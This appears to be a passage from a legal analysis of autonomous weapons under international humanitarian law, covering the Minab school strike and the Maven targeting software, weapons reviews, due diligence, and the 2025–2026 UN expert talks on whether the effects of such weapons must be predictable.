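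Experts have proposed several solutions. A court could reverse the burden of proof, so that the company has to prove it was not at fault. It could presume a fact, such as a causal link, unless the company disproves it. Legislators could also extend strict liability, which would make fault irrelevant. A 2024 European Union directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, uses presumptions. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective.

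Criminal courts can't adopt most of these solutions, because an accused person is presumed innocent until the prosecutor proves otherwise. The Rome Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. States have no comparable claim to be presumed innocent, so they could agree by treaty that a state which withholds its logs must disprove what the victims' state alleges. Such a treaty would go further than the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which does not shift the burden of proof.

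### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

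American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff prepare targets. Maven supported human decisions and was not an autonomous weapon. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack.

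Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described the causes to Bloomberg News, in an account carried by the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Planners were preparing more than 1,000 strikes for the first 24 hours, and Maven did in minutes work that had previously taken hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

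There is strong evidence that somebody could have known about the school. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst reportedly noticed changes to the site but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. This suggests that the United States had the relevant information, but does not show that the officers who approved the strike had it. A criminal court would need to know what each of them saw.

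The officials said some staff also expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven could have worked as designed and still have contributed to the strike if its users wrongly believed it checked for outdated information. The contract, the manual and the training materials would help show whether that belief was reasonable and who encouraged it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

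#### What outsiders could prove

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. The mission had to investigate from outside, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that it wrote to Washington three times without getting a reply. It attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawks, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Survivors said that missiles had struck the school twice, and the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile.

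The mission went further, concluding that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The attackers' state of mind is harder to infer from outside, because satellite images can show that the risk was obvious but not who looked at them. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials' account centres on an old classification. Both accounts could be true, but they would suggest different failures by different people.

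The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds are a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The Pentagon's own report could answer many of the open questions. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether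 anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete, and in October it still described the investigation as ongoing.

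## What must states do in advance so that effects can be foreseen?

After the strike on the hospital, a court would ask what the attacking state could have known when its user launched the munition. Other rules apply earlier, when a state develops or buys a weapon and decides where its forces may use it. A state can breach these rules even if nobody foresaw the strike. Governments disagree about whether the existing rules are strict enough for autonomous weapons, and have spent years discussing new ones.

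### Reviewing new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them. Membership doesn't reliably indicate whether a state reviews its weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy. Ukraine told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none, according to a meeting transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026).

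Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. The protocol's drafters did not expect states to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Approval can be conditional. For example, reviewers might approve the munition in the radar case for remote air bases but not for ports, because it confuses harbour radars with military ones. The user would learn more from that condition than from an overall error rate of 5 per cent.

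A weapons review covers only the version that was reviewed. By the rule of three, reviewers need about 300 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a munition errs less than 1 per cent of the time. If the developer retrains the software every week and nobody can show that earlier results still apply, reviewers need about 300 new error-free trials each week, or 15,600 a year. A munition that keeps learning in flight may change before anyone can finish testing it. Reviewers could instead let 100 copies learn in different surroundings and measure how far their behaviour diverges. This would show how much the copies vary, but not what any one of them will do over a particular city.

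New surroundings cause a similar problem. Reviewers can discover that the munition mistakes harbour radars for targets if a test includes one, but they cannot show that it will mistake nothing else. The cautious course is to approve a weapon only for conditions like those of its tests and to review it again before using it elsewhere, though an army at war may not want to wait for a second review.

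Outsiders can rarely check these reviews, because Article 36 does not require states to publish them and the ministry seeking the weapon usually conducts the review itself. If the attacking state never reviewed the munition, it was in breach before the strike. But to obtain reparation for the hospital, the victims' state would probably also have to show that a proper review would have prevented the strike.

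### Due diligence

A duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent a harm. Courts judge whether the state has met this duty by looking at its efforts, even if the harm happens.

The International Court of Justice explained how such a duty works in 2007, when it decided Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica. The court ruled that this was genocide and that Serbia had not committed it, but that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. The duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, so Serbia did not need to know exactly what the Bosnian Serb forces would do. It had close political, military and financial links with them and did nothing to restrain them.

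The court added that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. However, it awarded Bosnia no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have prevented the massacre. It also stressed that it was interpreting one convention, not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent harm.

In July 2025 the court took a similar approach to climate change in a non-binding advisory opinion. It held that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and called the standard stringent. The risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

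Neither ruling concerned weapons, so a lawyer who relied on them would need to find a similar duty in IHL. The most likely source is the first article of all four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. Few governments deny that a state must take steps, such as training and orders, to make its own forces comply. The ICRC believes that states must also use their influence over allies and customers to prevent violations they can foresee. The United States rejects this as a legal duty, though it says it encourages others to comply.

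The dispute would matter if a second state had supplied the munition. Under the general rules on assisting another state's wrongful act, the supplier is responsible only if it knew the circumstances. On the ICRC's reading of the conventions, the supplier might also be responsible if it *should* have known of the risk, for instance because the munition had already struck civilian radars in three other ports.

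#### The decision to field the weapon

Due diligence could also matter for the attacking state. If the strike was an honest and reasonable mistake, some lawyers would say the state did not break the ban on attacking civilian objects. The victims' state could still argue that officials failed to take care months earlier, when they issued the munition without testing it near harbours.

Harm is easier to foresee during procurement than at the time of use, because officials are deciding about many attacks at once. A ministry that buys 2,000 munitions, each with a 5 per cent error rate, should expect about 100 wrong strikes if its forces use them all in conditions like those of the tests. The ministry also has more options than the user. It can demand other tests, pay for a better sensor, or forbid its forces to use the munition in cities. According to a summary of a Stockholm International Peace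 Research Institute study published by UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, officials also specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews during procurement.

But a state that tested the munition thoroughly and still missed the fault would have met a duty of due diligence. Its victims would need another basis for a claim, such as the proposed system of war torts.

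### What the experts proposed in December 2025

None of these duties specifies how well a user must be able to foresee an autonomous weapon's effects. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) tried to fill in some of the detail. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a non-binding draft, records wording that states had provisionally agreed on.

The proposal would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Because the ban concerns effects rather than which target the weapon selects, a user who did not know which radar a munition would attack could still comply if every radar within its reach was military and far from any civilians. A user who understood the munition perfectly but did not know what was in the area could not comply. The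 user must also limit the effects. A user who launched 40 munitions, sure that half would hit civilian objects, would have anticipated the effects without limiting them.

#### Limits on the operation

The draft also asks states to limit the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own.

Suppose the port's 200 civilian radars are spread evenly across 100 square kilometres, and the user confines the munition to five square kilometres around two air-defence radars that her side has already located. The munition can then reach about ten civilian radars, and she can check on a map what each one stands on. If the smaller area excludes the harbour radars, they can no longer trigger the fault.

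But her map goes out of date. If four ships with radars enter the area every hour, a munition that circles for six hours may encounter 24 radars that were not there when she checked, while one that circles for half an hour may encounter two.

A limit on the number of engagements helps most with faults that all copies of a weapon share. Suppose one city in 20 contains a signal that every copy misreads every time, and the munition never errs anywhere else. If the attacker launches 40 munitions at once over each city, it will average two wrong strikes per city. If it launches one, checks what the munition hit, and stops if the target was wrong, it will average one wrong strike per 20 cities. The delay is a military disadvantage, because the enemy may switch off its radars after the first explosion.

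Restricting the types of target would do less in the radar case. The draft would restrict the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends limiting them to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays military, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers may be back in ordinary use by the time a weapon strikes it. However, the munition was already set to attack only military radars. It hit the hospital because it misidentified what it had found, and a limit on target types would not have prevented that.

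#### Changes during the mission

Under the draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning in real time. If the munition found no signals and could move its search to the next town, the user's checks would be useless. "Significantly" is open to interpretation, but presumably the weapon could choose a different route within the same area and could not add a new kind of radar to its list of targets. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye later said it understood that weapons may still act autonomously within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

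States should also make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a munition that destroys itself after an hour could comply even if it had lost contact with its user. This would limit how long it was dangerous, but the user could not stop it if it dived towards a hospital.

#### Testing and training

States should also test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. They should train commanders and operators to understand the weapons' limitations. A few test runs near a harbour radar would probably have revealed the munition's fault, but this would have helped the user only if somebody had told her about it. The US Army failed to pass on such information to its Patriot crews.

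The draft says only that states "should" take these measures. Parties to Additional Protocol I already *must* review new weapons, so for them the draft is weaker than existing law in that respect. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, recommended in *Box IV* (2026) deleting a phrase that presents the measures as additional to states' legal obligations.

### What changed by September 2026

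The December draft did not use the word "predictable". By July 2026, a new version required the weapons' functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. "Traceable" here roughly means investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output. The July version also dropped the limit on targets, and the ICRC asked the group to restore a limit.

On 3 September the group's Dutch chair circulated a revision. He removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations found "shall" too much like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He kept the predictability requirement and added an explanation of its terms, although some delegations objected that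 those terms were not agreed in IHL.

Delegations were still working on the evening of the next day, the last of the session, so the chair stopped the clock, and they reached agreement in the early hours of 5 September. The final report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also omits ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons, and covers only IHL instead of all international law.

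American and Russian diplomats insisted on removing the words "predictable" and "reliable", according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They also removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The talks were private, and neither government responded to the Post's questions.

Some of the idea survived. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told states when presenting the report that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects. Ireland and Norway also secured a new sentence requiring people to use their judgement to decide what measures are necessary to comply with IHL, and then carry them out, according to a participant's account in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간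 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (in Korean). In the radar case, for instance, the user or her commander might have to restrict the search area. But it is hard to choose the right area for a munition whose behaviour nobody can predict, and the report now contains less about what developers must do to make that possible.

#### Does the text cover the radar case?

States also argued about which weapons the text should cover. The final definition makes an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that a state might apply this phrase to any group that fits a data profile, such as people who wear uniforms or carry weapons. Weapons that choose their own targets could then fall outside the definition. According to OhmyNews, Pakistan, the ICRC, Brazil and others proposed "group of specific targets" instead, but the final text kept the original wording.

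The chair did put on record a narrower reading, in which the exception applies only to targets that people have themselves determined, such as a particular military formation, and not to a category from which the weapon chooses its own targets. The exception would then not apply to a munition that searches a city for any air-defence radar. If the user had chosen three particular radars for it to attack, she could argue that the exception applied, even though the munition might still mistake another radar for one of them.

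### The November 2026 conference

The final report left the decision on next steps to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

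The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a majority could not start negotiations on its own. By September, 70 of the 128 parties backed negotiations. In October, 163 states in a committee of the United Nations General Assembly supported a call for them. Resolutions there need only a majority but are not binding.

States agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop it. Anews reported that they can also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

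The ICRC wants the new rules to go further than the September report. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This test is stricter than the December draft, because it might rule out a weapon that behaves as expected for reasons nobody can explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others.

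Russia told other states in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control autonomous weapons but thinks each state should decide how. The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria argued for negotiations, saying another round of discussion would not settle anything the experts had left open.

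### How predictable is predictable enough?

Before the four terms disappeared from the text, delegations had asked what standard the terms set. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising the question. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain pointed out that "predictable" has no distinct legal meaning, but suggested "sufficiently predictable" rather than asking to remove the word. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine thought the requirement was common sense, since any responsible user would want a predictable weapon.

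No single percentage would work as a threshold. An error rate of 5 per cent might be acceptable over a remote air base and unacceptable over a port, and an error rate measures reliability rather than predictability. But IHL already relies on standards without numbers. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" or which precautions are "feasible".

Australia's comments suggest a better test, which is whether people can predict the weapon well enough to make the judgements that IHL requires. Suppose planners estimate that 40 munitions would kill between six and 60 civilians on average, depending on whether harbour radars confuse the munitions. Destroying the city's air defences would justify six deaths but not 60. The planners cannot tell whether the attack is proportionate, so the munition is too unpredictable to use in this attack.

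Testers then run the munition 100 times in a realistic replica of the port and see no errors. They can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate there is below about 3 per cent. At three deaths per wrong strike, the planners should now expect fewer than four deaths. The munition is now predictable enough to judge the proportionality of this attack, even though nobody knows which radar each copy will choose.

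This test still depends on how closely the copy resembles the real port, and it cannot reveal a fault triggered only by something the copy lacks. States would also be testing their own systems, usually in secret. These limits are good reasons to require realistic testing and preserve the results for investigators, but they do not show that "predictable" is too vague to use in a rule.

### Is existing law enough?

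The ban in the December draft partly supports the American and Russian view that existing law suffices, because it refers to what IHL already requires. Even the ICRC describes the July draft's version as reflecting the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If a user cannot tell whether her munition will hit military or civilian radars, launching it over a crowded port is probably already unlawful.

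Supporters of new rules reply that existing law leaves accountability gaps because it places duties on states and people, not machines, as the group's chair told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. But a new treaty would have to do the same, which weakens the argument. A better argument is that specific rules are easier to apply. Lawyers could argue for years about whether an attack on a port was indiscriminate. If the law required the user to set a search area and a time limit, investigators could check whether the user had done so and whether the munition had stayed within them. However, the December draft would not settle how large the area could be, so a user could technically comply by marking out the whole city.

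The United States already accepts similar limits as national policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, to stop or request the operator's input. The directive makes it hard to argue that such limits are impractical. But a government can change its own policy unilaterally. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the update by late September.

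Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If the munition hits fewer civilian buildings than artillery would, a rule that kept it out of use could lead to more deaths. A ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would not necessarily rule it out, because an army could still use a munition that it had tested in similar conditions and found more accurate. The ban would mainly affect weapons whose advantage over artillery nobody had measured. But like war torts limited to autonomous weapons, it would hold these weapons to a stricter standard than artillery whose record nobody had measured either.

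Trying to write new rules carries a risk for those who want them, because a government could cite the removal of "predictable" as evidence that states do not regard predictability as a legal requirement. Judges at the International Criminal Court relied on a deleted definition of recklessness in a similar way. The inference would be weak, because the report is not binding and delegations objected to the word for different reasons. Türkiye nevertheless took care to state that the text created no new obligations and that accepting it did not mean recognising customary law.

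States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The chair mentioned this possibility in March. Those states would then not need the consent of the United States or Russia, neither of which has joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. Several European countries have been leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could contain a strict duty to foresee their effects, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and the attacking state in the radar case might not be one of them.
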